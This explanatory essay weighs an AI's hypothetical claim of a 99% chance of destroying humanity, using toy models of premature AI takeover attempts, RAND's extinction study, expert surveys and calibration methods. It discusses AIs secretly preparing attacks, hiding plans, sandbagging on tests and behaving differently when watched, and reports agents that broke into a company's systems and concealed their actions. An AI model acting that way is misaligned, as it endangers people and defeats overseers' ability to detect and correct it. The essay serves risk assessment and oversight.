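An estimate of 99% is above every threshold in the table except the first. An AI with little fear of shutdown would need an estimate that high to justify an attempt, so it might attack only because it had greatly overestimated its chances. An AI that expects to be shut down soon has little to lose, so it might attack with an accurate estimate of 20%, and it can be more likely to attack than a more confident AI.

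Threatening to shut an AI down makes cooperation worth less to it, but the ability to shut it down quickly also lowers its chance of winning. The table leaves out this second effect. The same threat could deter a well-calibrated AI but encourage an attempt by one that overestimates its chances of escaping.

### The AI that attacks too early

With several AIs, the most overconfident may matter more than the average one, even if AIs have no general tendency towards overconfidence. Suppose each has a 40% chance of winning and would attempt a takeover if it estimated that chance at 60% or more. Their estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so about two thirds of them fall between 20% and 64%, and about one AI in five estimates its chance at more than 60%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempts a takeover is about 50% with three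 AIs and 90% with ten.

Peter McCluskey, who blogs about AI, made a related argument in 2023. He expected that some AI would wrongly believe it could take over the world before any AI actually could. He assumed fairly steady progress, many different leading AIs, and AIs that were not much more cautious than people. He imagined the first attacker as something like a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It might be very good at influencing public opinion, where it could see what worked, but much worse at fighting a war, where it had little experience to learn from.

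Competition would add to the danger. Waiting could improve an AI's plan and judgement, but a rival with different goals might act first. McCluskey's gut feeling was that, given those assumptions, something like this had more than a 10% chance. The imagined results ranged from a century's delay in technology to a lifeless Earth, so an AI could fail to take over and still destroy humanity.

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) gives a numerical example of a similar idea, in which 1,000 hostile AIs secretly prepare to attack. Each needs ten years to reach an 80% chance of victory, but has to guess how long it needs. The guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack usually comes after about four years, from an AI that wrongly thinks it is ready.

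titotal then tried fewer AIs. With ten, the first attack most often came at around seven and a half years and was almost always premature. With three, it had a reasonable chance of being on time. We can calculate these results directly from the model's assumptions:

| Number of AIs | Average time of first attack | Chance that the first attack is not early | Chance that it is at least four years early |
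|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero | almost 100% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 21% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 7% |

The averages differ a little from the most common times because a few attacks come very early.

In another version, developers release new AIs over five years. As the AIs improve, the preparation needed falls from ten years to one and their guesses become more accurate, but the older AIs still attack first. In 10,000 simulated histories, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

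These are toy models, as titotal says, and the dates come entirely from invented inputs. Their more general result is that an AI that has already decided to attack is likely to be more overconfident than a typical AI, so people shouldn't assume it is well calibrated even if AIs are on average.

### Would a capable AI wait?

An AI could allow for its own uncertainty by waiting until it was almost certain of winning, which can help a lot. In an earlier example, an AI that picked the best of a thousand plans estimated its chance of winning at 99% when the real chance was 50%. If it refused to act below an estimate of 99.999%, an error of the same size in log-odds would leave it with a real chance of about 99.9%. But this works only if the AI's errors are limited. An AI whose world model leaves out one kind of human response might estimate 99.999% for a plan that would usually fail.

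A dislike of gambling also raises the threshold. Suppose the status quo gives an AI 25 units of resources, winning would give it 100, and losing would leave it with nothing. If it cares only about the average number of units, it needs a 25% chance of winning. If it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less, it needs a 50% chance, because the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. titotal accepts that some AIs might be very cautious but sees no reason to expect all of them to be. An AI that placed an enormous value on controlling the galaxy might accept a one-in-a-million chance.

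There may also be far fewer independent AIs than in titotal's model, because a thousand copies of one system might make almost the same guess. If an error shared by all the model's AIs accounted for three quarters of the variance in their guesses, the first attack would come after 6.8 years on average instead of 3.5, and it would still be premature about 97% of the time. But with only two or three distinct AIs, or one that was far ahead of the rest, people couldn't count on an incompetent one attacking first.

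A patient AI would have good reason to stop a reckless one, since a failed attack would put people on their guard. It might report the reckless AI to the authorities while hiding its own plans. The AIs could also cooperate, but titotal doubts that an alliance among very different AIs would hold, because even the rational members couldn't be sure the others were rational. An alliance would also give people another chance to discover the plot.

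Rapid progress is a stronger objection. If an AI went from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, weaker AIs might never get the chance to attack. titotal accepts that the argument fails in this case, but thinks such a jump is very unlikely. The argument can also fail when progress is slower, if the early AIs know they are weak. When titotal spread the releases over 50 years and assumed the first AIs needed 100 years to prepare, later AIs overtook them and the first attack was well prepared. When the first AIs needed only 70 years, an early attack came first again, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

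Someone replying to McCluskey found it hard to imagine an AI so clever yet so wrong about its chances. Badly calibrated AIs would lose money on the stock market, for example, and developers would select better ones. Such selection should reduce overconfidence in general, but success at trading shares wouldn't correct an AI's estimates about a takeover. Selection would help more if developers also tested AIs in realistic conflicts, though an AI that recognised the test might behave differently in a real conflict.

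The same person suggested that an AI's disastrous mistake might be something else, such as building a more powerful successor that it couldn't control. That could happen without any takeover attempt, and an AI's estimate of its chances in a war would then be little help in judging the danger.

### Failed attempts as warnings

Some people hope that an early attack would fail and frighten humanity into acting before a stronger AI arrived. titotal considers this quite likely. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and led to decades of stricter airport security, and the Chernobyl accident helped slow the growth of nuclear power. An AI that deliberately killed people could provoke a larger reaction, perhaps including a ban on the most powerful systems.

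But an AI that overestimates its chances can still win. If it believes its chance is 99% and the real figure is 20%, an attempt would still destroy humanity one time in five. Whether an early attempt would make people safer overall depends on what would have happened without it.

Suppose an early attempt to destroy humanity has a 20% chance of succeeding. A stronger AI would later have a 90% chance of destroying humanity, but a failed early attempt would lead people to cut that to 30%. The early attempt then lowers the total risk from 90% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. But if the later risk was only 20%, and a failed attempt would cut it to 5%, the early attempt raises the total risk to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. These figures leave out the people who would die in a failed attempt.

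The damage could be hard to contain. Goldstein notes that human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by respecting borders or sparing civilians, because each side had similar things to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so it and humans might find it harder to agree on such limits. As titotal points out, a failed attack could also trigger others if the remaining hostile AIs expected a crackdown and acted before it came.

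The first AI to attack would probably be bad at judging its chances, and might be just as bad at fighting. If it failed in a ridiculous way, people could wrongly conclude that AI takeovers were nothing to worry about. titotal thinks a series of increasingly serious attacks would correct that impression, but if there were only a few hostile AIs, the second attack might succeed.

Smaller incidents can provide a warning with much less harm, and some already have. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reported growing worldwide concern after a series of hacking incidents involving leading developers' models. Australia's cyber security agency has issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing those risks.

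Developers can study such incidents by recreating them in simulation, as Anthropic did with one of several involving Claude in order to test newer models. In each incident, a single copy of Claude had acted alone and had not tried to hide the evidence. An AI attempting a takeover would probably hide its actions for as long as possible, so defences that catch failures like these might not catch it.

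## Other evidence on whether AI could destroy humanity

Anyone assessing the AI's 99% estimate can compare it with research on whether an AI could cause human extinction, forecasters' estimates of the risk, official reviews of what AI systems can do, and humanity's long record of survival. Little of this evidence is fully independent of the AI's simulation, because an AI trained on human writing has probably learned from much of it.

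### RAND's search for an extinction threat

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

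The team asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so the study addresses nearly the same question as the 99% estimate. It counted only the death of every human being as success. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The researchers examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction from pathogens or geoengineering, although either would be immensely hard for an AI to bring about and neither could happen by accident.

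They also concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements. It would need to have human extinction as a goal and to control the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally.

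The AI's claim assumes the goal, which leaves three requirements. If they were independent, the AI would need a 99.7% chance of meeting each one to have a 99% chance of meeting them all. With an 80% chance of each, it would meet all three 51% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since an AI clever enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. If meeting one always meant meeting the others, the chance of meeting all three would be 80%.

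"Immensely challenging" isn't a probability, and a task that is immensely challenging for people may be much easier for a superintelligence. The study also covers only three kinds of threat, and its three researchers had to imagine what an opponent far cleverer than themselves might do. Not finding a sure way to kill everyone doesn't show that none exists. But their point that people live almost everywhere doesn't depend on how clever the opponent is.

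### Taking control first

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that an AI could take control before trying to kill everyone. As an example of how few deaths this might require, the Observatory cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, with little resistance.

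A commenter objected that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. The Observatory answered that control makes killing easier, as many genocides have shown.

The Observatory is right that the difficulties RAND describes shrink once an AI has secure control. But Rotterdam is weak evidence about how likely an AI is to get that control and keep it. The Dutch surrendered to a neighbouring state whose army had already invaded, most could expect to survive the occupation, and other countries drove the occupiers out five years later. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender. The AI could hide its intentions, and the Observatory suggests that it might manipulate people's beliefs or hire them. The Observatory admits that this is speculative and that calculation can do little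 to settle it.

### The forecasting tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

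Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
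| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This is weak evidence that their extinction estimates are also too low, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on energy and weapons. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk. Faster progress may mean that a dangerous AI arrives sooner, but we can't infer from it whether that AI would defeat humanity.

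More discussion hasn't settled the disagreement either. In a later project, sceptics and people worried about AI spent dozens of hours on each other's arguments. The typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart on the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions the organisers found would be resolved by 2030, but they expected its answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

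### Surveys of experts

The institute now surveys a panel of AI experts regularly. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these median estimates:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
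| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. So they expect serious accidents or attacks but think a global catastrophe is much less likely. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could happen.

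In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when a similar question was put to a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for leaders in reducing existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, so a single answer can combine very different outcomes.

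Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the researcher survey with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on par with nuclear weapons. It reports critics' complaint that speculative dangers distract from present ones such as discrimination. This complaint is about priorities, so the 5% estimate could be accurate even if the critics are right.

Asking more people doesn't help much if they have all read the same books and heard the same arguments. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

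*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 researchers would be worth about five independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, because nobody can check these forecasts against an outcome.

### What a 5% risk implies about the 99%

A 5% forecast of the overall risk doesn't necessarily contradict the AI's 99%, which takes an attempt for granted. If a forecaster thinks only takeover attempts matter, then

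P(success, given an attempt) = 5%/P(takeover attempt).

With a 50% chance of an attempt, the forecast implies a 10% chance of success. With a 10% chance of an attempt, it implies 50%, and with a chance of just over 5%, it implies 99%. The researchers could therefore agree with the AI about its strength and still think the overall risk is low. Most surveys don't separate the chance of an attempt from the chance that it succeeds, and many answers also include the risk of people misusing AI or gradually handing over control to it.

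### Other AIs' estimates

Someone could also ask other AI systems for their estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question were five times as spread out.

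This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and concludes that the answers probably repeat what people have written. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, all 241 would provide little more evidence than one independent opinion.

Two patterns are harder to explain as models simply repeating what they have read. Estimates rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimates hardly changed, but their upper estimates rose. Kauk considers whether capable models are starting to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, but the data don't show this. The AI that gave the 99% figure might have learned from the same writing as the other models, so their agreement would add little evidence.

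### The public debate of September 2026

Estimates like these reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and an earlier Axios article collected the numbers that well-known people had given:

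| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", which can mean several outcomes |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
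| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | No figure | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios explains that within an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The people giving these estimates also know one another's views, so their estimates are not independent. A financial interest in AI or a career spent warning about it could influence somebody's estimate, but neither shows that the estimate is wrong.

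Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, made a statement closer to the AI's claim. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die. Like the 99% estimate, his forecast is conditional on the superintelligence existing. But his forecast is about loss of control, and he is less definite about how many people would die.

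### Humanity's survival so far

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If it had faced a constant one in 100,000 risk of extinction from natural causes each year, its chance of surviving that long would have been about 5% (0.99999^300,000). We can therefore be fairly confident that the natural risk is below one in 100,000 per year, or about 0.1% per century.

Humanity's record may understate the risk of extinction, because anyone who looks at it will find that humanity survived, even if the risk was high. Fossils of other mammals don't have this problem, and they also suggest a low natural risk, since a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. The risk isn't zero, however. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today.

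The record is far weaker evidence about human-made dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and the same calculation rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3.6%. A risk that high would compound to more than 97% over a century. Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligent opponent, so there is no record for that danger.

History makes it plausible that a more intelligent opponent could be fatal to humanity. Other human species, including the Neanderthals, disappeared after ours spread, although climate may have contributed. People have also wiped out many animal species without planning to. But those species hadn't built their opponents and couldn't switch them off. People can also choose examples that suit their argument, since other species, such as rats, have survived human attempts to get rid of them.

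### Official assessments in 2026

Newer evidence comes from the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which assessed real AI systems and concluded that those of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Computer Weekly, it also found too little evidence to say when or how later systems might do so. The report was similarly uncertain about AI's contribution to weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that practical barriers make it hard to tell how much AI increases the real danger.

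In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise judged that current AI capabilities are insufficient to cause a loss of control, though it noted growing evidence of the relevant abilities. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this judgement, so this is not a separate finding.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed review of 19 studies on eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as deception, persuasion and the ability to copy itself. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right thing and covered enough of it, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory.

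Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The evidence for deception was the broadest, while the two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world, and they add that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test that scores highly. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025.

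Tests can also miss some of an AI's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and may behave differently. It also says that failing to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low. An AI could deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, and testers would then underestimate its chances of destroying humanity.

If a system from early 2026 had claimed a 99% chance of destroying humanity, these assessments would have been strong evidence against that claim. They provide much less evidence about an AI far more capable than any system the assessors examined.

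### Whether 2026 has overtaken the RAND study

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in this incident. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

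The panel's preliminary report in July had already said there were no scientific guarantees that agents would follow instructions, according to Rudaw. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also led the *International AI Safety Report*, so the UN's findings aren't wholly separate from it either.

This evidence weakens some reasons for thinking that an AI couldn't meet RAND's requirements. The UN Scientific Panel on AI says that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. This is relevant to two of the requirements, having the goal and hiding it, although breaking into a company's computers is very different from wanting everyone dead.

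AI's cyber abilities have also grown. Anthropic at first voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and some forecasters took this as a sign that AI now had dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to two later Anthropic models. Better hacking might help an AI take over physical systems, but many of those systems still need people to run and repair them.

Operating without people is probably still the hardest requirement for an AI to meet. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Those robots would still need electricity, spare parts and factories, and people currently supply nearly all of these. The study's physical conclusions haven't changed, since people are as widely spread as in 2025. Its judgement of how hard the task would be for an AI was always less certain,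 and a year of rapid progress has made it even less so.

### Which errors the AI would share

The different kinds of evidence are wrong in different ways:

| Evidence | What it measures | How it could be wrong | Would the AI share its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND study | Whether three kinds of threat could kill everyone | It may miss other methods, or underrate a cleverer opponent | Few about physical limits, more about how people would respond |
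| Human forecasts | Usually the overall risk, including whether an attempt happens | Guesswork, shared arguments, unrepresentative groups | Many, if it learned from the same arguments |
| Other AIs' answers | What models have learned to say about the risk | They may repeat published estimates | Probably most |
| Survival so far | The natural extinction rate | It contains no opponent of this kind | Few, but it says little about AI |
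| Capability assessments | What existing systems can do in tests | Artificial tasks, older models, hidden abilities | Few, unless the AI distorts the tests |

The AI has probably read the RAND study and the replies to it. If its simulation already takes them into account, the study isn't new evidence, and people should ask how the plan overcomes the obstacles RAND found. If the simulation ignores them, the 99% estimate has an obvious gap. The most independent evidence would be something the AI couldn't have read, such as unpublished test results or details of a secret defence.

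## How to combine the AI's figure with other evidence

Anyone who hears the AI's report already has some opinion about whether it could destroy humanity. How much the report should change that opinion depends on how often AIs would make the same claim when it was false. Suppose a safety official initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI is capable, meaning that an attempt to destroy humanity would succeed. The official also thinks that nine times out of ten, a capable AI would claim a 99% chance of success.

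Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AIs in this position are capable, and 18 of those 20 make the claim. If 30% of the 980 incapable AIs also make it, there are 294 false claims, and only 18 of the 312 AIs making the claim (about 6%) are capable. If just 1% of the incapable AIs make it, there are about ten false claims, and about 65% of the AIs making the claim are capable.

Bayes' rule puts this in general form. Write *c* for the official's starting probability that the AI is capable, *t* for the share of capable AIs that would make the claim, and *f* for the share of incapable AIs that would. Then

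P(capable, given the claim) = *ct*/(*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

With *t* at 90%, the results are:

| Starting probability | 30% of incapable AIs make the claim | 10% do | 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 2% | 6% | 16% | 65% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 96% |

### Measuring false claims

The starting probability has to come from evidence such as expert forecasts and the RAND study, and people will keep disagreeing about it. The rate of false claims is easier to measure. Testers can give many AIs harmless tasks that the AIs can't do and count how often they claim a 99% chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates for programming tasks averaged 99%, would make that claim about almost anything, so an official who hears it from a model like that should keep their estimate at 2%.

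The count should include every false claim, whether the AI was mistaken, bluffing or agreeing with a leading question. An AI with nothing to gain from a harmless task has no reason to bluff about it, so some of the tests should reward AIs for sounding capable. Otherwise the measured rate of false claims will be too low.

The share of capable AIs that would make the claim matters too, since one planning an attack would probably keep quiet. If only 10% of capable AIs would make the claim, while 30% of incapable ones would make it as a bluff, hearing it should lower the official's probability that the AI is capable from 2% to 0.7%.

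### When the simulation may be unsound

An official who can inspect the simulation can judge it directly, using the faulty-argument formula from Ord and colleagues. The formula averages the plan's chance of working if the simulation is sound and its chance if the simulation is unsound, weighted by how likely each case is. If the simulation has a 30% chance of being sound, and the plan has a 5% chance of working if it isn't, the AI's 99% estimate becomes 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 33%.

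The 5% needs as much thought as the 30%, because changing it from 0% to 100% would move the final answer from 30% to nearly 100%. A reasonable starting point is what the official would believe if the AI had never run a simulation. The figure might need to be a little higher, since a flawed simulation can still be roughly right.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. A theory is the general understanding behind the argument, and a model applies it to one case. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons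 and got 15. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

The chance that the whole simulation is sound is then

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

If the official put these at 80%, 40% and 95%, the result would be about 30%. The 40% figure is the lowest because the model includes how governments and billions of people would respond.

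Even a careful argument can contain an error, and the chance of one grows with each step. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk itself. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument and corrected it.

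### Counting each doubt once

Using both methods to be extra careful counts the same doubt twice. Suppose the official measures a false-claim rate of 1% and reaches 65%. The official then remembers that the world model might be wrong, and puts 65% into the faulty-argument formula in place of 99%. The answer falls to 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 23%. But the false-claim rate already includes incapable AIs that report 99% because their world models are wrong, so the official had already allowed for that mistake in reaching 65%.

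Used separately, the two methods should give the same answer. With a starting probability of 2%, the other method matches the formula's 33% only if about 3.7% of incapable AIs make the claim. An official who believes that 30% of them do, and that this simulation has a 30% chance of being sound, gets 6% from the false-claim rate and 33% from the formula. At least one of those beliefs needs to change, unless the official knows something that sets this AI apart from the others.

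People who have the code and run logs can confirm that the AI reported its results truthfully, then use the formula to account for the remaining doubts about the world model. If they can see only the AI's outputs, the rate of false claims is the better guide.

### The outside view

People often estimate a plan's chances by imagining how it will unfold. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested how well this works by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final theses. The 33 who finished before the records ended took an average of 55.5 days, while their best estimates averaged 33.9. Only 30% of the whole group met their estimates. The students also gave a date assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that one.

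In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary coursework. On average, they were 74% sure they would finish by the time they predicted, but 37% did. This gap is about as large as the overconfidence that other researchers later measured in language models on programming tasks.

Buehler and his co-authors next asked students to think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about possible problems, and 7% about similar work in the past. When asked, most could remember missing an earlier deadline, but they tended to blame temporary causes. *Backward planning*, a later study, notes that researchers have found the same bias in many personal, academic and work tasks.

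Unlike a student's daydream, the AI's rollouts include failures, but only those its world model can produce. The students' results are also about lateness, and an AI may not share this human bias.

Asking students to recall their past work before predicting when they would finish a new assignment helped only slightly. Having them describe a plausible way they could finish it as close to the deadline as they had finished earlier ones helped much more. In that group, 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of students given no such instructions, and the predictions were no longer too optimistic on average. They were still off by about two days, but the errors now went in both directions. Someone questioning the AI could similarly ask it to describe a plausible way its plan could fail, as other ambitious first attempts have.

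Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. Observers predicting somebody else's completion time paid more attention to the person's past performance but expected the work to take longer than it did. People judging an AI's plan might likewise be too quick to assume it will fail.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Reference class forecasting applies the students' lesson. The forecaster uses the results of similar past projects, called a reference class, as the starting estimate. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends doing this without considering what makes the new project special, and says it is fairly reliable when the new project is broadly similar to the old ones.

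A plan to destroy humanity isn't broadly similar to anything with a known success rate. The blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* shows how much an estimate depends on which past cases are used for comparison. Humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But the post also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one and replaced it, which suggests about 100%. Giving the inventions nine times as much weight as the species produces an estimate of 10%, but that figure comes entirely from the choice of weights.

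The most useful reference class may be the AI's own earlier estimates of 99%. People can count how many came true without deciding whether an AI is more like a printing press or a new species. They still have to decide which of its earlier projects were similar enough to include.

### Breaking the claim into parts

Before collecting those earlier estimates, assessors need to know which abilities the 99% depends on. They can ask the AI how likely each step is to work if the earlier ones have, using a new conversation each time so that it can't adjust its answers to fit. If its answers average 98% across 20 steps, the plan's chance of success is about 67%, which contradicts the 99%. They should also ask about fallbacks, because multiplying the chances along a single route understates the chance that a plan with several routes will succeed.

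Checking whether an AI's answers are consistent can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests language models on pairs of statements such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Someone could also ask the AI for the chance that its plan succeeds and, separately, for the chance that people stop it. If it answers 99% and 20%, at least one answer is wrong, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%.

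Consistent answers prove much less. If a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, the check misses its mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the questions. An AI that always answers 99% and 1% would pass the check whether it was right or wrong.

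### Questions with known answers

For the steps that resemble ordinary work, assessors can test the AI's judgement as they would test a human expert's. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a method called the classical model, which investment bankers and volcano researchers, among others, have used. Experts answer the questions that matter and some "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then give more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions.

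For each question, an expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 90% chance that the truth lies between the low and the high. Over ten independent questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about once. Such an expert would miss three or more questions about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more only 0.2%. Colson and Cooke report that across 33 studies, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, even though they were professionals answering questions about their own subjects.

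Seed questions for the AI should be about harmless events that pose the same difficulties as its plan. Examples might be how many people will follow an unexpected safety warning, or whether a team will beat strong opponents at a game it has never played. The AI has to register its answers before anyone knows the results, so that it can't later present only its successes.

More questions give a better test, but only if they differ enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used seed questions to weight several language models, and the group's accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. Questions with a common cause add less information than independent ones, because one surprise can affect all the answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo,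 2026) estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Dependence between questions can also make a well-calibrated expert score badly under the usual method.

Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting experts by their scores beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) warns that such results may not carry over to quantities that the seed questions don't cover. Colson and Cooke's 2018 article also notes that there may be no expertise at all in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. Those would include the outcome of a takeover attempt.

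### Correcting the figure

Recalibration replaces the AI's stated probabilities with observed success rates, and people can do it without knowing why the AI was wrong. If the AI gave each of 200 difficult projects a 99% chance of success and 140 of them worked, people should treat its next 99% for a similar project as 70%.

The choice of scoring formula seems to matter less than having real results. Hathidara tried six ways of rewarding a small model for accurate confidence during an online shopping game. With all six, the trained model gave a step from a successful attempt higher confidence than a step from a failed one at least 82% of the time. When training rewarded only performance on the task, the figure was 56%, close to guessing.

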